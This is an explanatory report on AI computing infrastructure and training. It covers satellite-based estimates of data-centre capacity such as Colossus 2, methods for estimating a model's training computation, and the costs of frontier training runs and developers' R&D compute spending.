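At its launch, the database covered about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. It had grown from 13 sites to 17 by the time Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* compared several rankings of large campuses, and it reached 86 sites in September 2026 and 96 in November. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the calculation depends on the world's total computing capacity, which is itself estimated from chip sales.

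More than half of the world's AI computing capacity is probably missing from the database. The researchers looked for the largest sites first, and much of the missing capacity is likely in data centres under 100 megawatts. They still think they have missed at least one former record holder, and a large site outside the United States would be the easiest to overlook.

Satellite images also don't show who rents the chips. The Amazon site in Madison County has about 214,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists its user as "Anthropic (speculative)". Decent circumstantial evidence supports this. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in three states. Indiana had only about half of them, so Anthropic must have been using other Amazon sites too. The June data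 listed no user for DayOne Nusajaya, which has nearly half a gigawatt.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tried a similar approach on Colossus 1 and a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, comparing visible construction with the milestones the companies had announced. It treats satellite images as one tool for independent verification and identifies questions they leave unanswered.

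### Colossus 2 and its owner's claims

Colossus 2 is the best case for comparing an owner's claims with what outsiders can see, because Elon Musk often posts figures and many people have photographed the site.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI launches world's first Gigawatt AI supercluster* repeated the claim, along with a plan for 1.5 gigawatts by April. But Tom's Hardware reported that a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. That is far too little to keep the chips from overheating at a gigawatt.

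According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had 239 megawatts of IT power at that time. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that is 335 megawatts for the whole facility, about a third of what Musk had announced. He had promised 1.5 gigawatts for April, when the site had 490 megawatts of IT power, or just under 700 megawatts for the whole facility. Facility power probably passed a gigawatt by mid-June, five months after the announcement. IT power was still slightly below a gigawatt in the November list.

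SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, gave much lower figures in the prospectus for its own share offering. It described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the GPU servers. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 239 megawatts. The second cluster had 110,000 newer GB300s and 220 megawatts. SpaceX also described a next phase of at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 megawatts. Altogether, that makes

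(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 megawatts

and

440,000 chips × 2.53 = 1.11 million H100-equivalents

These are the figures in the table at the start of the section, so the estimate for the world's largest cluster comes mostly from its owner's prospectus. As an independent check, the researchers examined images from June and found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generating capacity for about 900. Both are a little below 946, but close enough that SpaceX had likely completed most or all of the next phase.

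According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, Musk said in September 2026 that Colossus 2 already had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s in operation, 550,000 chips in all. Counting each chip as 2.53 H100s gives 1.39 million H100-equivalents, 25% more than the outside estimate.

Musk's count could well be right. SpaceXAI added about 220,000 chips between April and June, so it could have installed another 110,000 by September. The November figure for the site is unchanged since June and may be out of date. Epoch AI also expects its estimates for record-holding sites to be off by more than a factor of 1.3 about one time in five, and 1.39 million is within that factor. The 1,246 megawatts in the July list would be about right for 550,000 chips. But xAI already advertised the site as having 550,000 chips in January, when it had roughly 110,000,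 so Musk's count alone is not strong evidence.

His plans for the rest of the year are less believable. He expected another 660,000 GB300s by late December, though he said the last 220,000 would take some luck. If they all went to Colossus 2, the site would have 1.21 million chips. These would need about 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, based on the 2 kilowatts per GB300 implied by the prospectus plus IT overhead. Epoch AI projects 1.5 gigawatts for February 2027, and even that depends on SpaceXAI adding mobile coolers. "Operational" could also mean anything from chips that have been switched on once to chips that are training a model.

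Colossus 1, the older site in Memphis, shows how well the numbers can agree when an owner publishes exact chip counts. Musk listed 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the total is

200,000 + 30,000 × 2.53 = 276,000 H100-equivalents

which is the number in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The power figures also fit. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres and their power supply, counted 12 gas turbines in satellite images, with a total of about 198 megawatts. It added 300 megawatts from the grid to get roughly 500. The estimated 340 megawatts of IT power would need 476 megawatts with a PUE of 1.4.

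SpaceXAI rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the cluster's mix of chips was inefficient for training SpaceXAI's Grok models, and that Anthropic uses the cluster for inference.

### What paid trackers and local reporters add

A satellite image can show how many turbines stand at a site, but usually not whether they are running. In late January 2026, reporters flew a thermal drone over the Mississippi power plant that serves Colossus 2, and the footage showed xAI running turbines there. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes 27 turbines without permits at the site. The footage was good evidence that the site was drawing substantial power, though the amount was far below a gigawatt.

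Commercial trackers study a cluster's suppliers as well as its site. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, studied the accounts of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out gas turbines. In 2025 Solaris had about 400 megawatts of turbines working for xAI. xAI also accounted for about 1,140 megawatts, or 67%, of Solaris's 1,700-megawatt order book. An analyst who read those accounts knew roughly how much generating capacity xAI wanted, well before anyone could photograph the turbines in place.

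SemiAnalysis also reported that xAI had installed about 200 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 within six months, enough for around 110,000 GB200s, according to The Decoder. SpaceX's prospectus later gave almost the same figures, but the match is weaker evidence of SemiAnalysis's ability to estimate independently than it seems, because Musk had mentioned 110,000 GB200s publicly. The firm also projected that Colossus 2 would overtake the computing capacity of Meta and Anthropic by the third quarter of 2025. By Epoch AI's dates, the site had no computing capacity until October, when it had slightly less than New Carlisle alone.

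SemiAnalysis publishes extracts from its data-centre model in a newsletter and sells the full version, mainly to investors, cloud companies and their suppliers. An investment firm that holds shares in a turbine company can easily justify a subscription, but most academics and local newspapers probably can't. They can use Epoch AI's database for free and check for themselves when land was cleared and roofs were built in the free Sentinel-2 satellite images, but they would have to buy the sharper images needed to count cooling fans.

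## How much computation goes into one model?

The size of a site doesn't show how much of its capacity went into any one model, so outsiders estimate each model's training computation separately, in total FLOP. The two main methods are to count the arithmetic that the model and its training data require, or to calculate how much the chips could have done in the training time. Epoch AI prefers the first method when the details are available, according to *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, because the second usually involves a guess about utilisation.

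### Counting the arithmetic

For a language model, the rule is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. In the forward calculation, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is 2 operations. The backward calculation takes about twice as many, or 4 more. If the model goes through the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

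Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, makes a good test because Meta published both inputs and the total. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 3.79 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Meta probably used the same rule, so the match is only weak evidence that the rule is accurate. The rule leaves out some arithmetic in the attention layers that uses no parameters. In a benchmark of the same model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is 9% more than the rule gives, and it would bring the whole run to 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

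For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for each token count toward training computation. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Someone who counted all 685 billion would get 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-V3 took more computation to train than Llama 3.1 405B.

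Epoch AI can also add up the operations layer by layer. This gives about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP for the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than five million times as much.

### Counting the hardware

The second method needs no information about the model:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training had taken roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100s. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which a V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

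2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported the actual speed, 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip on 16,384 chips. Over the 54 days covered by Meta's log of interruptions, that comes to

16,384 × 400 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 54 × 86,400 = 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is almost 20% below Meta's total, even without subtracting time lost to failures. The log probably covers only part of pre-training. At that speed, the full run would have taken 67 days even without interruptions, and Meta also lists a stage that used only 8,192 chips.

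Confusing number formats can cause a larger error. Meta's 400 trillion operations per second is about 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak and 20% of its 8-bit peak. An outsider who combined the 40% with the 8-bit peak would get twice the right answer.

### What is missing for a closed model

Developers of closed models, whose parameters they keep private, usually don't publish the number of parameters or training tokens. Knowing one number isn't enough to work out the other, because the ratio between them varies. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on about 39 tokens per parameter, but it trained the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Assuming the larger model's ratio for the smaller one would underestimate the smaller model's training computation by a factor of almost 50.

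Outsiders therefore often estimate computation from hardware. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an estimate from a third party. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles). Epoch AI used these figures to estimate spending, but they can also be used to roughly calculate FLOP.

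Utilisation in large runs is typically 30% to 50%, according to Epoch AI. Using the 16-bit peak and the lowest value of every input gives 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The highest values give 7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 7.6 times as much.

All three guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, though. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. Let R be the ratio between the high and low ends of the combined range. The ratios for chips, days and utilisation are 2.5, 1.83 and 1.67, so

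ln R = √((ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.83)² + (ln 1.67)²) = 1.21

R is then about 3.4, and the range narrows to roughly 1.4 to 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This calculation treats the 30% to 50% as the same kind of range as the other two. It also assumes 16-bit training throughout, so the total could be higher if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers for some of the work.

If the hardware is unknown too, Epoch AI can estimate the computation from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against training FLOP, using models whose computation is known. It then reads off the FLOP that matches the closed model's score and takes the median over all benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known totals that it had left out of the fits. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

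The error for closed models could be larger. A developer with better training methods reaches a given score with less computation, so this approach would overestimate how much the developer used. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Researchers can also estimate training compute from cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

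### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

The factor of 6 is wrong for reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate its own training material. Suppose it writes eight attempts of equal length at a task, and the developer uses two of them to update the parameters. At about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, the total for each token of length is

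8 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 28 operations per parameter

Applying the usual rule to the two attempts the developer kept would give only 12. If the developer trained on all eight, the total would be 64 and the rule would give 48. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many the developer trained on, and would also have to add any computation by models that scored the attempts.

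Utilisation is hard to estimate in the hardware method because the average falls as more of the time goes to generating attempts. If 100,000 H100s spend 30 days on reinforcement learning, they perform 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% of their 16-bit peak, but 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 10%.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them to do so with reinforcement learning. Outsiders know little about how much computation this extra training takes. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI assumed that it took between 1% and 30% of the computation used for the underlying model.

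Benchmark scores don't help much either, because reasoning models also improve their scores by using more computation when they answer. Epoch AI therefore gives no FLOP estimate for o1, o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People also disagree somewhat about what to include. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from the main total. It uses the term to mean further training of an existing model in a distinct phase. If a large model writes training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include any of the computation that went into the larger one.

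### Published estimates

The table lists some of Epoch AI's estimates. Most of them, and the confidence labels, come from a mid-2025 list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Model and release | Estimate in FLOP | Date of estimate | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | mid-2025 | second-hand reports of hardware and duration | low precision |
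| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | mid-2025 | benchmark scores | low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | mid-2025 | published parameters and tokens | high precision |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | mid-2025 | hardware, training time and xAI's statements | high precision |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | mid-2025 | apparently benchmark scores | low precision |
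| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | mid-2025 | comparison with other models | speculative |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | September 2026 | Grok 3's resources and an assumed increase | no label, but "significant uncertainty" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | no figure, probably less than GPT-4.5 | September 2025 | argument from training methods | uncertain |

Epoch AI labels the compute estimates in its main database by how accurate it considers them. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 30. Its mid-2025 list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP contains 33 models, and it named another 22 that it believed to be below that level but couldn't confidently exclude. This uncertainty matters for laws that set thresholds in FLOP.

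The database's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label allows anything from 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The leaked details suggest a much narrower range. Transformer, a publication about AI, cites a leak reported by SemiAnalysis that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days at 30% to 50% utilisation would perform 1.9 to 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the leak is accurate, the estimate of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is probably within a factor of two.

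The GPT-4.5 figure in the table is more doubtful. It is only about a quarter of 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the midpoint of the range calculated above from Epoch AI's own hardware figures. The hardware-based estimate is probably more accurate, because Epoch AI had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about FLOP. In September 2025, Epoch AI also expected GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4.

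Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for about 100 days. To reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak or 29% of their 8-bit peak. Since 57% is above the usual range, the estimate fits better if xAI did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. At 30% to 50% of the 16-bit peak, the total would be between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The estimate of hours is based largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague".

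The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are also hard to reconcile. xAI's chart showed roughly equal computation for Grok 4's pre-training and reinforcement learning. If Grok 4 had at least as much pre-training as Grok 3, its total should be about double Grok 3's, but the two estimates differ by only 9%. The Grok 3 estimate may be too high, despite its "high precision" label. Or the chart may have counted chip time, in which case reinforcement learning would have contributed fewer FLOP than the chart suggested.

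### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training computation for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the previous one. According to Transformer, continuing that trend would have required 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. About 325,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need 90 days to do that much computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of only 384,000 H100s for all purposes at the end of 2024.

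Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why OpenAI didn't follow the trend. Until recently, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, the stages that follow it. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made additional post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training computation roughly tenfold without losing performance.

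Suppose a model used 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 unit for post-training with older techniques. With the new techniques, a model could match it using 10 units for pre-training and 1 for post-training, a total of 11 units instead of 101. Epoch AI cautions that the factor of 10 is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked the time, the computation for experiments and the right data. Larger models take longer to attempt each task, which slows every experiment. OpenAI was also under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.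 OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve, but it could have got one by training a small model to imitate a larger one.

The argument is persuasive but indirect, because OpenAI has not published the size of either run. It also covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks the total computation for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

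Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline. It cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training, post-training would match pre-training in eight months. After that, developers could sustain this growth only by expanding the whole run at a similar rate.

However, more computation does not guarantee a better model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training computation, according to Epoch AI. Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded that but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

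### Closed models of 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though the model was more than a year old. There may well have been larger runs. xAI discloses more about its hardware than most developers, which makes its runs easier to estimate.

A search found no published FLOP estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or any other closed model of 2026, though some may exist. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes a post in which Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the number of chips used for Astra at "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer took this to mean server racks, but 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million GPUs, about 18 times as many as at the whole Abilene site. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the figure meant GPUs when he called it "the first run that we’ve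 trained on more than 100,000 GPUs".

Brockman's remark also implies that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 each used no more than 100,000 GPUs, which agrees with Epoch AI's upper figure for GPT-4.5. For Astra, the length of the run, the utilisation and the number format are missing. If 100,000 GB200 GPUs ran for 60 to 120 days at 20% to 35% of their 8-bit peak, they would perform between 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that Epoch AI was likely right to predict that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

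It would still leave Astra below the long-term trend. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 in July 2025 would have led to a training run of about 3.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by September 2026.

### What the largest site could do

Outsiders can also calculate a ceiling from the size of a site. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents. If all of its chips worked on one model for 100 days at 35% of their 8-bit peak, they would perform

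1.112 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 100 × 86,400 = 6.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

That is about 13 times the estimate for Grok 4. The assumed utilisation is generous, since Nvidia's GB200 benchmark with DeepSeek-V3 reached only about 21% of the 8-bit peak. At 21%, the ceiling would be 4.0 × 10<sup>27</sup>, or eight times the Grok 4 estimate.

An actual run would probably be much smaller. Chips arrive gradually. In April 2026, Colossus 2 had only about half the IT power it had by mid-June. SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, and developers need chips to run experiments and serve customers. Suppose that half the chips were in place on average during the run and that SpaceXAI used 40% of them for training. At 21% utilisation, the run would use 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4. The 40% is invented, because nobody outside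 the companies knows the real share.

A ceiling can be far above the computation actually used, even for a much smaller cluster. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of 24,000 H100s, though *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that pre-training used at most 16,000 of them. With the same assumptions of 100 days and 35% of the 8-bit peak, the full cluster's ceiling is 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, almost four times what Meta used.

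For Grok 3, the same method gives a ceiling much closer to Epoch AI's estimate. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, which puts the ceiling at 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The comparison is partly circular, because Epoch AI used the available hardware to make its estimate. Still, a ceiling is probably most useful for a developer like xAI at that time, with one dominant cluster and relatively few customers to serve.

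## What does a frontier training run cost?

Published costs for the same model can differ by a factor of 20, often because they measure different things. Four figures are easy to confuse:

- Rent for the final run is the market price of the chip time in the run that produced the released model.
- Amortised cost of the final run is the part of the hardware's price that the run uses up, plus electricity.
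- Development cost covers all the research behind the model, including experiments, failed runs and staff.
- Capital cost is the money needed to build and equip the cluster.

### GPT-4, from $40 million to $800 million

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, give enough information to work out all four for GPT-4:

| Figure | Estimate | Question it answers |
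|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | $40 million | How much of the hardware's value did the run use up? |
| Rent for the final run | about $80 million | What would it cost to repeat the run on rented chips? |
| Development cost | about $140–190 million | What did OpenAI and its partners spend to arrive at GPT-4? |
| Capital cost, hardware only | $800 million | How much money did someone need before training could start? |

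The lowest and highest figures describe the same chips. Someone had to pay $800 million for them, but they could do other work after GPT-4 was finished. Cottier and colleagues therefore charge the run only for the value the chips lost while it lasted. They assume that the value falls by about 28% a year as better chips appear:

value at start = purchase price ÷ 10<sup>0.14 × age in years</sup>

amortised cost ≈ value at start × 0.32 × length of run in years

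If the chips were two years old when training began, $800 million of hardware was worth about $420 million. A run of 95 days, the length suggested by the leaked details, would then use up $35 million of that value. Energy accounts for 9% of the total cost on average, so including it brings the estimate to $39 million.

The $80 million for rent is less exact. It is based on a finding that estimates from cloud prices were, on average, about twice the amortised ones. For 25,000 chips running for 95 days, it implies a rent of $1.40 per chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised figure for frontier models because large developers own their chips or negotiate private prices. But amortised cost leaves out the owner's profit and interest, which a developer that rents has to pay.

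The estimated hardware cost of development is $90 million over the whole project. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost for the four models studied, which gives the range in the table. Most of the rest was pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares.

That range is probably too low. It assumes that a model's total computation is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, whereas Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was about 10 times. If the same ratio held for GPT-4, computation would have cost about $400 million, and staff would bring the total to between $440 million and $490 million. This calculation is rough because it applies a ratio from a whole company's spending in one year to an earlier model. But it shows that $40 million and nearly $500 million may both be correct figures for GPT-4, the first for the final run's computation alone and the second for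 all computation and staff.

Cottier and colleagues also found that the amortised cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Later models seem to have stayed near this trend until mid-2025. At about $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI uses as the typical rent, the 246 million hours estimated for Grok 4 would cost $490 million. If we guess that the amortised cost is half of that, it comes to $245 million, compared with $310 million on the trend.

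The cost of training GPT-4.5 is harder to estimate. The middle values of Epoch AI's estimated ranges for cluster size, run length and rent give about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million if all three were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek published a much lower figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links. The calculation is simple:

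| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure covers rent for the final run, and the $2 rate is an assumption, not what DeepSeek paid. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data, and the figure doesn't include staff. Post-training was very cheap, but it used material from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose development cost is not in the table.

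DeepSeek's chip-hour figure is believable. Training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so each chip must have performed 343 trillion useful operations per second during pre-training. Nvidia later reached 368 trillion with the same model on H100s. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different formula and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below that figure. It predicted a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumed chips rented for about $1.16 per hour.

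Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), or 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. It also took about 11.5 times as much arithmetic, so DeepSeek's chips did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's. DeepSeek-V3 needed less arithmetic because it uses few of its parameters for each token, and it still performed as well as Llama or better.

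*Rethinking LLM Advancement* acknowledges that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but it treats the model as evidence that better algorithms can improve AI even without more computation, and that export controls on chips cannot completely stop a country from building near-frontier models. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

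The defenders are probably right about the chip-hours, but the critics have a better case when they object to people treating $5.6 million as enough to pay for a company like DeepSeek. Epoch AI's cost model, described below, gives a capital cost of roughly $110 million for a site with 2,048 such chips, about 20 times the rent for the run. The cost of the research behind DeepSeek's model is harder to estimate. At three other developers, final training runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on computation for research and development. If the same was true of DeepSeek, it spent $25 million to $58 million on that computation, excluding staff costs.

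Other developers besides DeepSeek have had cheap final runs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. At $2 per hour, that is $4.2 million, far less than the cost of running OpenAI. The guide puts the cost of Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, at about $2.75 million.

### A gigawatt for 100 days

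As a current example, suppose a developer uses a whole site with one gigawatt of IT power for a 100-day run. Epoch AI estimates that such a site has a capital cost of $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The capital cost is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

The following illustrative calculation writes off the servers over 5 years and the buildings over 15. It assumes that the site draws one gigawatt on average, about 80% of its peak facility power, and that electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour.

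| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26 billion × 100 ÷ (5 × 365) | $1.42 billion |
| Buildings, land and utilities | $12 billion × 100 ÷ (15 × 365) | $0.22 billion |
| Electricity | 1,000 MW × 2,400 hours × $70 | $0.17 billion |
| Total | | $1.81 billion |

The total depends most on how long the servers last. It rises to $2.8 billion if they last three years and falls to $1.4 billion if they last seven. Writing off the buildings over 10 years instead of 15 adds only $110 million, and doubling the price of electricity adds $170 million.

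Five years is a reasonable middle value. Anthropic's equipment leases for Google chips run for five years, according to Tom's Hardware. Cottier and colleagues' method depreciates new hardware faster, because chips lose the most value early on. By their formula, $26 billion of new servers would lose $2.3 billion in value in the first 100 days.

The example also leaves out interest. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's junior debt seems to trade at a yield of around 8.5%. If a site's owner paid that rate on the full $38 billion, interest would add $885 million over the 100 days, raising the total cost by half. This helps explain why rent is so much higher than amortised cost.

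Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every chip and every year, although real prices vary with the hardware, the buyer's bargaining power, local wages and taxes. Its estimate for a particular site could therefore be far from the actual cost.

Few if any runs have used a full gigawatt. The roughly 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra would need about 209 megawatts of IT power. On the same assumptions, they would cost $7.9 billion to install and house, and using them for 100 days would cost about $380 million. The 2.4-fold trend would have put the cost of a run at about $860 million by the time of Astra. Astra's run may have lasted longer than 100 days, but it would have had to last more than seven months to cost that much.

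### How developers divide their spending

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending on computation in 2024 remains the most detailed for a leading developer. By this estimate, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion that year, with 26% going to inference, 7% to the final training runs of released models, and the remaining two-thirds to other research and development.

The estimate depends on how OpenAI accounts for research spending. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would make up about 8% of research and development spending instead of 10%. The reports also relied on documents from September 2024 that included projections for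 the rest of the year.

In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on computation for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the models each company released:

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D computation | Share for final runs |
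|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for the Chinese companies are reliable, but the shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars, using wide ranges for utilisation and rental prices. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out MiniMax's video models gives a share of about 12%, but that calculation still includes the research spending on them.

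Even so, final runs were a minority of spending at three companies of very different sizes. A developer that follows the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

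Anthropic's prospectus gives newer but less detailed figures for a much larger developer. According to Tom's Hardware, serving paying customers took 44% of Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later. The estimate of at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 doesn't give a separate figure for final training runs. If final runs took 10% to 23% of that total, as at the other three companies, they would have cost $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion in six months. Their true cost could easily be lower, since the total includes staff use of Claude.

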